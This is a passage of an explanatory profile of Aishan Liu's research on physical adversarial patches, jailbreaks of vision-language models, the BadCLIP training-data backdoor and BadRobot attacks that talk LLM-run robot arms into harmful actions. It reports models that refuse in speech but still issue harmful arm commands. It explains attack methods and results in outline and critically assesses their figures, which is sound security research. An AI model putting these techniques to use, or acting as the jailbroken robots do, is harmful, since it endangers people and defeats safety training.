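# Aishan Liu on adversarial attacks and jailbreaks of multimodal and embodied AI

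## How did Aishan Liu's research begin, and how can a physical object fool a vision model?

Aishan Liu (刘艾杉) is a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing who studies how AI systems fail under attack and how to make them more robust. Liu's research began with computer vision, where a printed sticker or an oddly shaped piece of metal can make a neural network misread the picture from a camera or scanner. It later moved to models that handle images and text together, and to robots controlled by such models. Nearly all of this research is joint work. Liu has also co-authored papers on gender bias in language models, defences against model theft, and the robustness of quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision to reduce the computing resources they need.

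Liu earned a bachelor's degree (2013), a master's (2016) and a PhD (2021), all at Beihang. Wei Li and Xianglong Liu supervised the doctorate, during which Aishan Liu interned at Tencent's AI Lab (2019) and was a visiting student with Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney (2020) and with Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley (2021). Liu's personal homepage, whose latest news item dates from January 2025, gives the title of associate professor in Beihang's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, though the title may have changed since then. Liu was still at Beihang in July 2026, when *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) listed Liu in the School of Computer Science and Engineering. Liu also lists workshops on adversarial machine learning at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, in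 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Publishing House of Electronics Industry, a Chinese publisher, released the textbook 人工智能安全导论 (*Introduction to AI Security*), with Liu as the first of six authors. Liu and two of the co-authors taught an undergraduate course of the same name at Beihang that spring.

### Terms

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the classic case, the alterations are pixel changes too small for a person to notice. A physical attack instead uses a real object or printed pattern as the adversarial example, which reaches the model through a camera or scanner.

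Liu's later work adds two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, or in the examples the model receives, and activates with a chosen trigger. BadCLIP (2024), which Liu co-authored, planted one in a model that learns to match pictures with text. As early as 2020, Liu was first author of an attack on embodied agents, which are real or simulated robots whose actions an AI model chooses.

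Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can see inside the model, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a given pixel changed. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and sometimes can't even experiment with those. An attacker can't send the same suitcase through an airport scanner a thousand times, for example. Attackers usually get around this through transfer, which means building the pattern on a model they can inspect and relying on it to work on the closed one too.

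### How a physical attack works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so that its error on a set of images goes down. A physical attack runs the same machinery the other way: the weights stay fixed, the pattern changes, and the error goes up. In a general form, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;c\sim C}\Big[L\big(f(R(x,\delta,c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

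Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $\delta^{*}$ is its final version. The scene $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from a collection of images $D$, and $c$ is one set of viewing conditions (angle, distance, lighting) from the range $C$ that the attacker expects. $R$ produces the image the model would receive with the pattern in place under those conditions. The loss $L$ grows as the answer from the model $f$ departs from $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over these images and conditions, and $\arg\max$ picks the pattern with the highest average.

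For a flat sticker, $R$ first pastes the sticker into the image using $(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta$, where $M$ is a mask with ones where the sticker goes and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker starts from noise or a chosen texture, pastes it into a batch of images, varies the view at random, computes the loss, and uses the gradient to adjust every pixel of the sticker to raise the loss. After many rounds, the attacker prints the pattern, sticks it on a real object, and takes photographs.

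The average matters because a pattern that works on one image from one angle tends to stop working when the camera moves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of averaging in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*. The model's accuracy fell to 22.26% when they included image distortion in the patch's training, compared with 30.70% when they left it out. Including rotation made a difference of only about one percentage point.

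### Stickers at the check-out

PS-GAN (2019), an early system of Liu's, generated scrawl-like patches to attack autonomous-driving systems and was designed to make the patches look less out of place. Liu and Jiakai Wang share first authorship of the following year's study on automatic check-out, in which a camera and a network that recognises the goods replace the barcode scan. Earlier patches worked on the kinds of image they were trained on but poorly on others, and Liu and colleagues wanted one sticker that would work on almost any product.

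Neural networks rely heavily on texture to recognise things, so the team took 200 images that were hard for the model to classify and blended their textures into a starting pattern, which was already close to the border between many classes. Networks also respond most strongly to particular features of each class, so the team generated synthetic "prototypes", images tuned to get the highest possible score for one product. They trained the patch on 3,000 prototypes, while the rival methods used 10,000 photographs.

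The test set covered 200 product categories, and the patch took up less than 0.4% of each image. With white-box access to ResNet-152, a standard recognition network, the patch cut accuracy to 5.42%, while the best earlier method cut it to 19.78%. On product classes not used to train the patch, accuracy fell to 7.23%, against 31.62% for PS-GAN. The patch worked much less consistently on other networks. Accuracy fell to 22.24% on the closely related ResNet-101, but only to 73.72% on VGG-16, which has a different architecture and on which a simple patch method from 2017 did just as well.

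For the physical test, the team used the photo recognition of Taobao and JD, two of the largest Chinese shopping platforms, as a stand-in for a shop till. The team could not see inside either system. Before the attack, Taobao identified the products correctly in all 80 photographs and JD in 95% of them. With the printed stickers on, accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD. These are large drops, but the test covered only four products, and the paper reports no photographs with a blank sticker in the same place, so some of the drop may come from covering the packaging.

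### Camouflage for a car

In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed both weak transfer and the fact that most physical patterns look like garish noise, which people notice. Liu is the second of the paper's six authors. They targeted vehicle recognition, using a paint job as the pattern.

The method starts from an attention map, a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to a network's output. Different networks produce similar maps for the same object, so an attack on the map is more likely to transfer to other networks than an attack on features specific to one network. The optimisation breaks up the hot region over the car and spreads the heat into the background. A second term in the objective keeps the paint close to an ordinary picture, such as a smiling-face sticker, and preserves its outlines most strictly because people rely on shape.

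In a driving simulator, with black-box access, the camouflage cut ResNet-152's accuracy from 73.51% to 32.49%. It affected object detectors less, lowering Faster R-CNN's precision from 86.04% to 62.11%. For the physical test, the team put laser prints of the camouflage on a toy car and photographed it 144 times. They said limited funds and conditions kept them from going further. In this test, the accuracy of one classifier, Inception-V3, dropped from 58.33% to 31.94%, and the precision of Yolo-V5, then a recent detector, dropped from 100% to 92.36%. The classifiers recognised the toy only 40 to 58% of the time even without the camouflage, so these results are weak evidence about real vehicles.

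In a survey of 106 people, the camouflage scored 60.4% for naturalness, compared with 43.4% for the best rival. But as the weight on naturalness increases, the paint reverts to the original picture and the classifier's accuracy recovers. A later paper with Liu as seventh of nine authors, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023), is entirely about measuring naturalness.

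### Metal in the scanner

Painting an object does not fool an X-ray machine. A beam of initial intensity $I_0$ that passes through a thickness $x$ of material comes out with intensity $I=I_0e^{-\mu x}$, where $\mu$ depends on the material's density and atomic composition. The false colours on an inspector's screen therefore reflect the object's material and thickness, and the image shows its shape but not its surface texture.

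Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built their attack on that in *X-Adv*, which appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. Liu and Jun Guo are joint first authors. The team fitted a formula to scans of known materials so that they could use gradients to compute how a small 3D object would look on the screen. They adjusted the object's shape until a detector failed to detect the knives beside it. They also used a search algorithm to choose positions where the object did not cover the knife, since even a plain steel box would hide a knife from anyone by covering it, and so would prove little.

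The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the items and raises fewer false alarms. On a public set of baggage scans, the attack lowered the score of DOAM, a detector designed for X-ray images, from 74.02 to 23.05. Metal objects of the same kind, without the optimised shape and position, lowered it only to 67.79, so clutter alone does not explain the drop. The main form of the attack makes the detector mislabel items. A variant designed to hide the items from the detector caused more missed detections but a smaller drop in the score.

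For the physical test, the team printed 16 metal objects, packed them with borrowed belongings, and took 80 scans on a type of commercial machine common at stations and airports.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.35 | 95.35 |
| Objects in the best position | 33.16 | 24.67 |
| Objects slightly shifted and rotated | 50.97 | 57.38 |
| Objects placed at random in the case | 76.17 | 75.57 |

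The lower rows matter most for judging the practical danger, because luggage shifts on the way to the belt and much of the attack's strength depends on where the objects lie in relation to the knife. The vendor's detection software was a trade secret, so Liu and colleagues trained their own detectors on scans from the machine. The results apply to that class of software, and no product in service has been shown to fail. The team reported its findings and countermeasures to two providers of X-ray inspection and to an airport checkpoint.

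### Crowds and lanes

*Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting* (Shunchang Liu, Jiakai Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the attacks to software that estimates how many people are in a picture. Aishan Liu is the corresponding author. The patch covered 0.83% of the image in digital tests. In 110 photographs with a printed version, a counting model that was not used to design the patch was off by 135.4 people on average.

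The lane-detection work involves no attacker. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), with Liu as corresponding author, used a simulator to test lane-detection software on 14 kinds of natural "illusion". These included fence shadows, tyre marks and street lights on wet asphalt. Accuracy fell by 5.37% on average, and by 7.39% for shadows. In joint simulations with the driving systems OpenPilot and Apollo, some of the illusions led to wrong decisions and crashes.

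These results apply to the networks of their time. In a 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that lane detectors still lost 5.27% of their accuracy. They also tested driving systems built on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and the GPT-graded scores for those answers fell by 2.03%. The smaller drop doesn't show that the newer systems are sturdier, because lane detection accuracy measures the position of lines on the road, while the GPT-based score measures the quality of a written answer.

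### Defences

Liu's general defensive work deals mostly with the original, digital kind of adversarial example. *Towards Defending Multiple Lp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2023), with Liu as first author, addresses attacks that measure and limit their changes to an image in different ways. One attack may cap the largest change to any single pixel, while another caps the sum of all the changes, and a network that resists one may not resist the other. The paper alters batch normalization, the step that rescales signals between a network's layers, so that one network can withstand several kinds of attack.

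Two other projects study which networks are robust. RobustART, which Liu dates to September 2021, compares more than 1,000 network designs and more than ten training techniques on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A 2023 CVPR paper, with Liu as one of three joint first authors, studies how a network's design affects whether robustness gained in training generalises. Comparisons on this scale can separate the effects of design and training, which a test of four or five models cannot do. However, a ranking based on stored photographs does not show how well a network would perform on a physical object in front of a camera.

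The X-ray experiments support that doubt. The standard defense is adversarial training, which involves generating attacks, adding them to the training images with the correct labels, and training again. When Liu and colleagues did this with bounded pixel noise, the detector gained little protection against metal objects. Training on X-Adv's own objects worked far better. The detector then scored 53.47 under attack, compared with 19.20 for an undefended detector of the same family, and still scored 73.49 on clean scans. A separate classifier for spotting tampered scans did poorly on objects made by a method it had not been trained on.

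Adversarial training usually lowers a model's ordinary accuracy, but the crowd-counting team found that training on their patches made some models count better on datasets not used in their training. In the best case, the average error fell by 376 people. The 2026 defence for lanes mixes regions from difficult images into the training pictures and adds a protective text prefix for the vision-language models. It raised robustness by 4.23% on lane detectors and 3.82% on the driving models.

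Even the best-defended X-ray detector still lost 20 points to an attack it had trained against. The X-Adv paper describes the human inspectors who help check luggage as the main obstacle to a real smuggler, and recommends that airport checkpoints take care to keep them.

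## How easily did multimodal models give way to jailbreaks and hidden triggers?

A vision-language model processes images with the same kind of network that the stickers and camouflage fooled, but an attacker may get dangerous instructions from it instead of a wrong label. In tests that Liu co-authored in 2024 and 2025, the best commercial models refused almost every harmful request stated plainly, but most models complied once someone disguised the request. Zonghao Ying, also at Beihang, is first author of the five jailbreak studies that supply most of the evidence.

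### The image as a second way in

In a typical vision-language model, an encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector passes them to a language model, and the language model writes an answer that depends on both the picture and the question. A jailbreak therefore has two inputs to work on. In general form, the attacker looks for

$$(v^{*},t^{*})=\arg\max_{v,\,t}\;P\big(y_h\mid v,t\big)$$

where $v$ is the image, $t$ is the text, and $P(y_h\mid v,t)$ is the probability of a harmful answer $y_h$ given both. The image is the easier one to search. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient, while words have to be swapped whole.

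Adding vision also seems to make models refuse less. In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared vision-language models with the language models inside them, and in every pair but one the vision-language model gave harmful answers more often. They suggest that training a model to handle images weakens its earlier safety training. But the vision-language models were also given a harmful picture, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the picture.

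Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, attacked through the picture and the text together. Liu is the second of seven authors. Earlier attacks mostly altered the picture alone and tied it to one topic, so a picture made for questions about bombs was of little use for questions about drugs. The team first changed the pixels of an ordinary picture, within a small limit, so that the model was more likely to comply with any question. A separate language model then used each failed reply to reword the question for another try. The first step needs the target's weights, but not its training data or its operator's hidden instructions.

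The attacks targeted three small open models with requests from 13 categories. The comparison attacks, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues and by Xin Liu and colleagues, change only the image. The figures are average attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Plain request | Image only (Qi) | Image only (Xin Liu) | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.41 | 44.01 | 47.76 | 68.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.82 | 61.74 | 69.21 | 79.48 |
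| InstructBLIP | 37.99 | 54.11 | 63.95 | 67.52 |

The first column looks alarming mainly because of the scoring. In five categories, such as financial advice and political lobbying, an answer could count as harmful for lacking a disclaimer or for not avoiding politics, and plain requests counted as successes at least 80% of the time. The combined attack's advantage is much clearer in the other eight categories than in the overall averages. In those eight, plain requests to MiniGPT-4 worked 5.3% of the time on average, Xin Liu's attack 20.4% and the combined attack 53.1%.

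The combined attack's lead was small on InstructBLIP, where Xin Liu's attack did better on illegal activity (66.53% against 50.79%). The paper's headline advantage of 29.03 points is larger than the combined attack's lead over either image-only attack on any of the three models. That average appears to include tests where the rival attacks had to use a picture made for a different topic.

The reworded text accounted for much of the attack's success. When Ying and colleagues restored the original question, the success rate on MiniGPT-4 fell by up to 49.5 points. Success also fell when they replaced the altered picture with a plain photograph of a panda, leaving an attack on the text alone. Against four commercial models (Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot), to which the team had only black-box access, the success rate averaged 22.5 points lower than in transfer between the open models. That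 test used only 50 requests per model.

### GPT-4o by text, picture and voice

Within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it against its predecessor, GPT-4V, in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*. Liu is the second of four authors. They used more than 4,000 starting queries, about half text only and half text with images, and analysed over 8,000 responses. GPT-4o was also the judge for the main figures, so it graded its own answers.

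GPT-4o was weaker than GPT-4V against plain harmful text. It gave harmful answers to 24.3% of requests about physical harm, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4V. Under text jailbreaks, GPT-4V was usually the weaker model. Well-known jailbreak templates from the internet failed every time on both models, presumably because OpenAI had blocked them. An attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques succeeded about 62% of the time on each. The highest success rate, 83.1% on GPT-4V, came from the text half of the team's own bi-modal attack, without an altered image.

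The paper concludes that existing image-based attacks were largely ineffective against both models. Its results support this more strongly for GPT-4V than for GPT-4o. One set of images, from the FigStep attack, shows the harmful request as text with blanks to fill in. Across the ten categories, the average success rate on GPT-4V fell from 14.6% with plain text to 7.8% with these images. On GPT-4o it rose from 16.2% to 24.0%, and for fraud from 12% to 48%. The second set of images lowered success in most categories, and the team guesses that OpenAI's systems apply stricter checks when they detect a harmful picture.

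Voice was new in GPT-4o, and the team could test it only by hand through the phone app. They used 200 clips of synthetic speech, made from 40 requests (ten per category) in five versions each. Plain requests read aloud never worked. The persuasion attack succeeded in 80% of spoken attempts and 87.5% of written ones. For the text half of the bi-modal attack, the rates were 85% and 90%. Attacks that rely on strings of odd symbols always failed when spoken, since the symbols are lost when read aloud. With 40 requests, a five-point gap is only two answers, so the other attacks worked about equally well in speech and text.

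### DeepSeek in two languages

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng et al., March 2025) tested the safety of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu is the seventh of its nine authors. The team wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese security standard for generative AI, and 1,000 more with jailbreaks added. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people also checked all the jailbreak responses from the two main models, V3 and R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

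| Average share of harmful answers, plain requests | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% |

Ying and colleagues report that the models did 21.7 points worse on English requests than on Chinese ones. That average is correct, but nearly all of the gap comes from R1. V3 did only 3.6 points worse in English, and it did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct.

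They attribute R1's poor results to its visible reasoning, which they think gives attackers more to exploit. The jailbreak results make this hard to accept as a full explanation. With jailbreaks added, V3 became the more vulnerable model, with attack success rates of 95 to 100% in many categories, against roughly 80 to 95% for R1. Visible reasoning should have hurt R1 there too. The two models also differ in training, and the study didn't test a version of R1 with its reasoning hidden.

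Nor was collapse under jailbreaks inevitable for models of that time. Tencent's Hunyuan gave harmful answers to just 1.9% of the jailbreak set.

In a test of 1,300 queries on DeepSeek's vision-language model, VL2, attacks using text in the image had a success rate 20.31 points higher than attacks using pictures of the subject. The low success rates for picture attacks, 4 to 6% even in some of the worse categories, are misleading because VL2 often replied with gibberish, which the judge counted as safe.

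### How far to trust an AI judge

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so nearly all these figures depend on a language model's verdict. The GPT-4o study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Ying and colleagues ran four judges over the same answers. For plain requests about illegal activity, they gave these shares of harmful answers:

| Judge | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
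| Search for refusal phrases | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| ChatGPT, shown only the answer | 71.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown request and answer | 1.3% | 5.9% |

ChatGPT rates GPT-4V as by far the more dangerous model, but the other three evaluation methods rate GPT-4o as more dangerous. The team found that ChatGPT sometimes counted a bare apology as a successful jailbreak. The phrase search recognizes standard apologies but can mistake a refusal in unusual words for a jailbreak. For health advice, it flagged 80% of GPT-4o's answers, while Llama Guard and ChatGPT flagged none.

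*SafeBench* was an attempt to improve both the questions and the marking. Liu is second author and one of three corresponding authors. The team asked ten language models which kinds of request were most dangerous and combined their answers with company policies to produce 23 categories. The models then wrote 1,000 requests for each category. GPT-4o scored every request for feasibility, harmfulness and suitability, and the team kept the top 100 in each category, or 2,300 in total.

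To make the matching pictures, one model described a scene, a second drew it and a third described the drawing. If the two descriptions differed, the picture was revised.

Five small open models act as a jury. Each gives a verdict and reasons, reads the others' reasons, and may change its mind before a majority vote. To check the jury, five volunteers labelled answers to a smaller set of 500 queries. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

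$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction is needed because most answers are safe. Two judges who each called 95% of answers safe at random would still agree about 90% of the time.

The jury's agreement with the volunteers scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect, which was higher than the other methods tested. Average agreement between single jurors and the final verdict rose from 0.37 before discussion to 0.61 after it, but jurors who simply gave in to the majority would produce the same rise. The 0.89 score is therefore more important, though it comes from the developers' own test with five people. All five jurors were also among the ten models that wrote the requests, so a kind of harm that none of them recognises could be missing from both the questions and the marking.

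Large gaps between models probably hold despite these doubts. With no jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the queries and GPT-4o to 3.4%, while the open model Qwen2-VL-2B gave them to 55.1%. No plausible judging error could reverse a gap that large. Differences of two or three points are less reliable, as are comparisons between studies that used different judges.

Good behaviour on plain requests was also a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Qwen-VL-Chat's rate on plain queries was 10.4%, much better than the 30.5% and 35.2% of two other open models. Under three kinds of jailbreak, its rate rose to between 50 and 68%, about the same as theirs.

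### The ATLAS contest

In spring 2025 the same circle of researchers opened the problem to outsiders with a contest, ATLAS 2025. It drew 86 teams, according to *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a report Liu co-wrote. The contest was part of CVPR's *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*, whose programme entry lists Liu among fourteen names.

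Entrants received harmful requests and had to turn each into a picture and a short text that would get a model to comply. The first round used 180 requests from *SafeBench* against two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, with white-box access. The top 20 teams advanced to a second round with new requests and another model that they could not inspect. The organisers used a single language model to judge which attacks had worked, and they admit that it was less reliable on borderline cases.

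The best score was 96.95% in the first round and 93.56% in the second. Many successful entries hid the meaning of a request in an innocent-looking diagram, or split the request between the picture and the text so that neither looked harmful alone. In one team's tests on a Qwen model, pixel changes alone succeeded 72.8% of the time, disguise alone 64.6%, and the two together 91.6%.

The first-round leader dropped to 66.22% in the second round, while the eventual winner had placed only fifteenth in the first. Ying and colleagues take the uneven second-round results as a sign that some white-box attacks transfer badly, but the requests also changed between rounds, so the scores can't show how much transfer alone mattered. The contest had no defence track, and the organisers suggest adding one.

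Liu co-authored two more attack papers in 2025. *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* spreads a harmful request across a series of reasoning steps in a conversation. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* redirects an AI agent by planting content in more than one kind of input. The 2026 edition of AdvML@CV, *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision*, also has agents as its theme and announced a new challenge on them.

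Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so none of the percentages above measures a current leading system. Researchers still use the two-sided attack, however. In January 2026, Noheria and Yao (2026), in *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, combined reworded text with image noise that they adjusted step by step based on the model's replies. They report that this significantly raised the success rate against vision-language models while keeping both text and image natural.

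### A trigger hidden in the training data

BadCLIP shows how an attacker can plant a backdoor before a model is finished, whereas a jailbreak starts from a finished model. Liu is the third of the paper's six authors and one of its two corresponding authors. The attack targets CLIP, a model that matches images with text and whose image encoder many vision-language models reuse.

CLIP trains on huge numbers of captioned pictures from the web. For picture $x_i$ with caption $t_i$, training lowers

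$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity the model computes between a picture and a caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates those captions. The loss falls as a picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others.

This formula doesn't check whether a caption is true. An attacker can put a small patch on some pictures, caption them all with one chosen object, and leave them where a data collector will find them. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses "umbrella" as the chosen object. A model trained on such data learns to match any picture containing the patch with "umbrella". It handles ordinary pictures normally, so routine tests don't reveal the attack.

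The usual remedy is to train the model a little more on clean pairs, which tends to break such an artificial link. BadCLIP is designed to survive this. The attacker tunes the patch in advance so that the model already represents patched pictures as similar to the target's captions and to real photographs of the target. Learning the backdoor then takes only slight changes to the weights, which are hard to detect. The backdoor is also hard to remove with clean training, because the clean data include real pictures of the target, which maintain the association. In the BadCLIP experiments, the backdoor still worked after such training and got past detection methods.

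Later results are similar. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect attack success across five model designs and 19 defences, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The attack needed to poison only 0.3% of the training data. The paper also explains mathematically that the backdoor persists because it and clean training push the model's weights in similar directions.

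## Can a robot run by a language model be talked into doing harm?

Somebody still has to act on the text a jailbroken chat model produces, but when the same kind of model plans a robot's movements, its output goes to the motors. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person could get such a robot to do harm just by speaking to it. About two in three attempts on a real robot arm succeeded.

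The first author, Hangtao Zhang, and the corresponding author, Shengshan Hu, are both at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Liu is tenth of the twelve authors on the version presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The first version, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) posted in July 2024, does not list Liu, so Liu probably joined late and in a supporting role.

### From a spoken request to a moving arm

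The team built an embodied agent from parts that were common at the time. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text. A language model breaks the request into steps and picks a function for each step from a fixed list, such as moving to a coordinate, gripping an object or wiping a table. If a step involves an object, a model that can process images finds the object in the camera picture. The language model then outputs a short reply and a list of functions. A speech program reads the reply aloud, while a controller calculates the joint angles and moves the arm.

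The attacker has strict black-box access, which means they can only talk to the robot, as any user could, and do not know which language model it runs on.

The paper counts a robot as jailbroken if either its words or its actions are unsafe. In simplified notation, an instruction $i$ is a successful jailbreak when

$$S_L(i)=0\;\lor\;S_A(i)=0$$

where $S_L$ is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $S_A$ does the same for the action. A robot arm that shouts abuse without moving therefore counts as jailbroken. The attack success rates in the paper are narrower and count only harmful actions.

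### Three weaknesses

The paper's "contextual jailbreak" works much as a chatbot jailbreak does, by getting the language model to play a malicious character. The controller then carries out the model's harmful plan without judging its purpose. Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks worked less well than simply asking for the harmful action. The team collected 100 of them from the internet, in five types, and their success rates on GPT-4-turbo ranged from 1% to about 15%, compared with 25% for the direct request. Such jailbreaks usually give the model a new role, which clashes with its instructions to control a robot. Even when the model adopts the new role, it tends to respond as if it had no arm. The contextual jailbreak keeps the robot role and changes only the character.

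In safety misalignment, the model refuses in its spoken reply but still includes the harmful action in the accompanying function list ($S_L=1$ and $S_A=0$). Pressing the model to fill in the action part makes this more likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training uses a lot of ordinary prose but very little code and very few robot commands. That is plausible, but they didn't examine any model's training data.

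In conceptual deception, an attacker describes a harmful act as a series of harmless-sounding movements. A model that refuses an order to injure someone may accept an order for the motion that causes the injury. The paper attributes this to a poor "world model", meaning the language model's grasp of what its actions will lead to. A simpler possible explanation is that the model reacts to alarming words, which the rewording removes. The team noticed that GPT-4, which did the rewriting, mostly swapped a few key nouns and added gentle adverbs.

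### Results on five models

The test set had 277 harmful requests in seven categories: physical harm, privacy violations, pornography, fraud, illegal activities, hateful conduct and sabotage. Each figure below is the share of requests that led to a harmful action, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Plain request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
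| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Yi-Vision | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Every attack worked better than plain requests on every model, but the most effective attack varied by model. The contextual jailbreak was much weaker on GPT-4o than on GPT-4-turbo, probably because OpenAI keeps patching its models against role-play. Safety misalignment held up better and was the strongest attack on GPT-4o. The effectiveness of conceptual deception varied least from model to model.

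Even without an attack, GPT-4-turbo obeyed 79% of sabotage requests, which include acts that look much like ordinary household tasks, such as hiding someone's keys or spilling water on electronics. Its average for plain requests in the other categories was about 16%, so the attacks made a bigger difference to the more obviously harmful requests than the overall averages suggest. For privacy violations, the contextual jailbreak raised the rate from 3% to 82%.

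The paper overstates these increases because it counts the starting rate as part of the rise. It reports that the contextual jailbreak "increased" success by 215.9% on average. Across the five models, the success rate under attack averages about 2.15 times the rate without the attack, which is a rise of about 115%. For GPT-4o, the rate went from 0.24 to 0.45, an increase of 87.5%, but the paper's method would give 187.5%. The paper's figures for the other two attacks, 193.8% and 213.7%, contain the same error.

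Some of the harmful actions counted in these digital tests may be commands that no tabletop arm could carry out, because the function list has a catch-all entry that lets the model describe in words anything the arm has no function for.

The team also attacked existing systems in simulation. Attack success rose by 0.60 on average against Code as Policies, in which a language model writes programs for a robot, but the test used only a handful of requests. An attack on ProgPrompt, a simulated household agent, counted as successful if the system didn't refuse and tried to carry out the request in some way. VisProg, an image-editing system that splits its work among separate modules, resisted the attacks better than the others.

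### On a real arm

For the physical test, GPT-4-turbo controlled two commercial arms, a UR3e and a smaller myCobot. The team tried five requests from each category, making 35 trials per attack. The attacks succeeded 68.57% of the time on average, compared with 22.85% for plain requests. Both figures are slightly below GPT-4-turbo's averages in the digital tests.

A 22.85% success rate over 35 trials is eight successes. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 39% for plain requests, and from 52% to 81% for an attack that succeeded 24 times in 35. These ranges don't overlap, so the attacks clearly worked. But five requests per category are too few to show which kinds of harm are easiest to get from a physical robot.

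The paper gives differing accounts of the practical risk. Its feasibility analysis describes the attacks as easy for non-experts, but its ethics statement describes "expert-level physical access" as a significant barrier and adds that an attacker would need a robot without basic safety monitoring and a dangerous object within its reach. The experiments fit the feasibility analysis better on how hard it is to talk the robot into a harmful plan, since the attacker used only speech. But the ethics statement is right that such a plan does little damage if the arm has nothing dangerous to pick up. The team shared its findings with affected robot makers and AI developers before publication.

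GPT-4 scored how harmful the responses were, and AI judges may be unreliable. The target models also date from 2023 and 2024. However, the basic result does not depend on this one set-up, because *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) independently got other robots to accept harmful tasks.

### Two defences

The team tested two defences, both on LLaVA-1.5. The first checks whether the reply and the action agree. A language model converts the $n$ tokens of the action list and the $m$ tokens of the reply into vectors $a_i$ and $l_j$, and the check computes

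$$c=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}M_{ij}\cos(a_i,l_j)$$

where $M_{ij}$ gives more weight to closely related pairs. A refusal next to a harmful command should produce a low score.

This reduced attack success rates by about 22% on average, but unevenly. The rate fell from 0.36 to 0.21 for safety misalignment, the attack this defense suits, but only from 0.40 to 0.34 for the contextual jailbreak and from 0.60 to 0.58 for conceptual deception. The defense helped less with those two because the robot's words and actions match when it agrees to do something harmful and then does it.

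The team also tried fine-tuning the model on experience from a virtual environment, to improve its grasp of physical consequences. Conceptual deception fell from 0.60 to 0.49, which gives some support to the world-model explanation. But the contextual jailbreak rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and safety misalignment from 0.36 to 0.38. The team thinks the extra training weakened the model's earlier safety training. Ying, Liu and colleagues suspected the same side effect when language models learn to handle images. The team also calls for human oversight, safety standards and regulation.

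### Newer models still act on what they refuse in text

BadRobot's newest target was GPT-4o. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between words and actions with tighter controls, on seven much newer models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the model, the task and the objects the same and changed only how the model responded. The five tasks included stabbing a doll and putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and the team used little or no adversarial prompting.

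| How the model responds, in text or simulation | Refusal rate |
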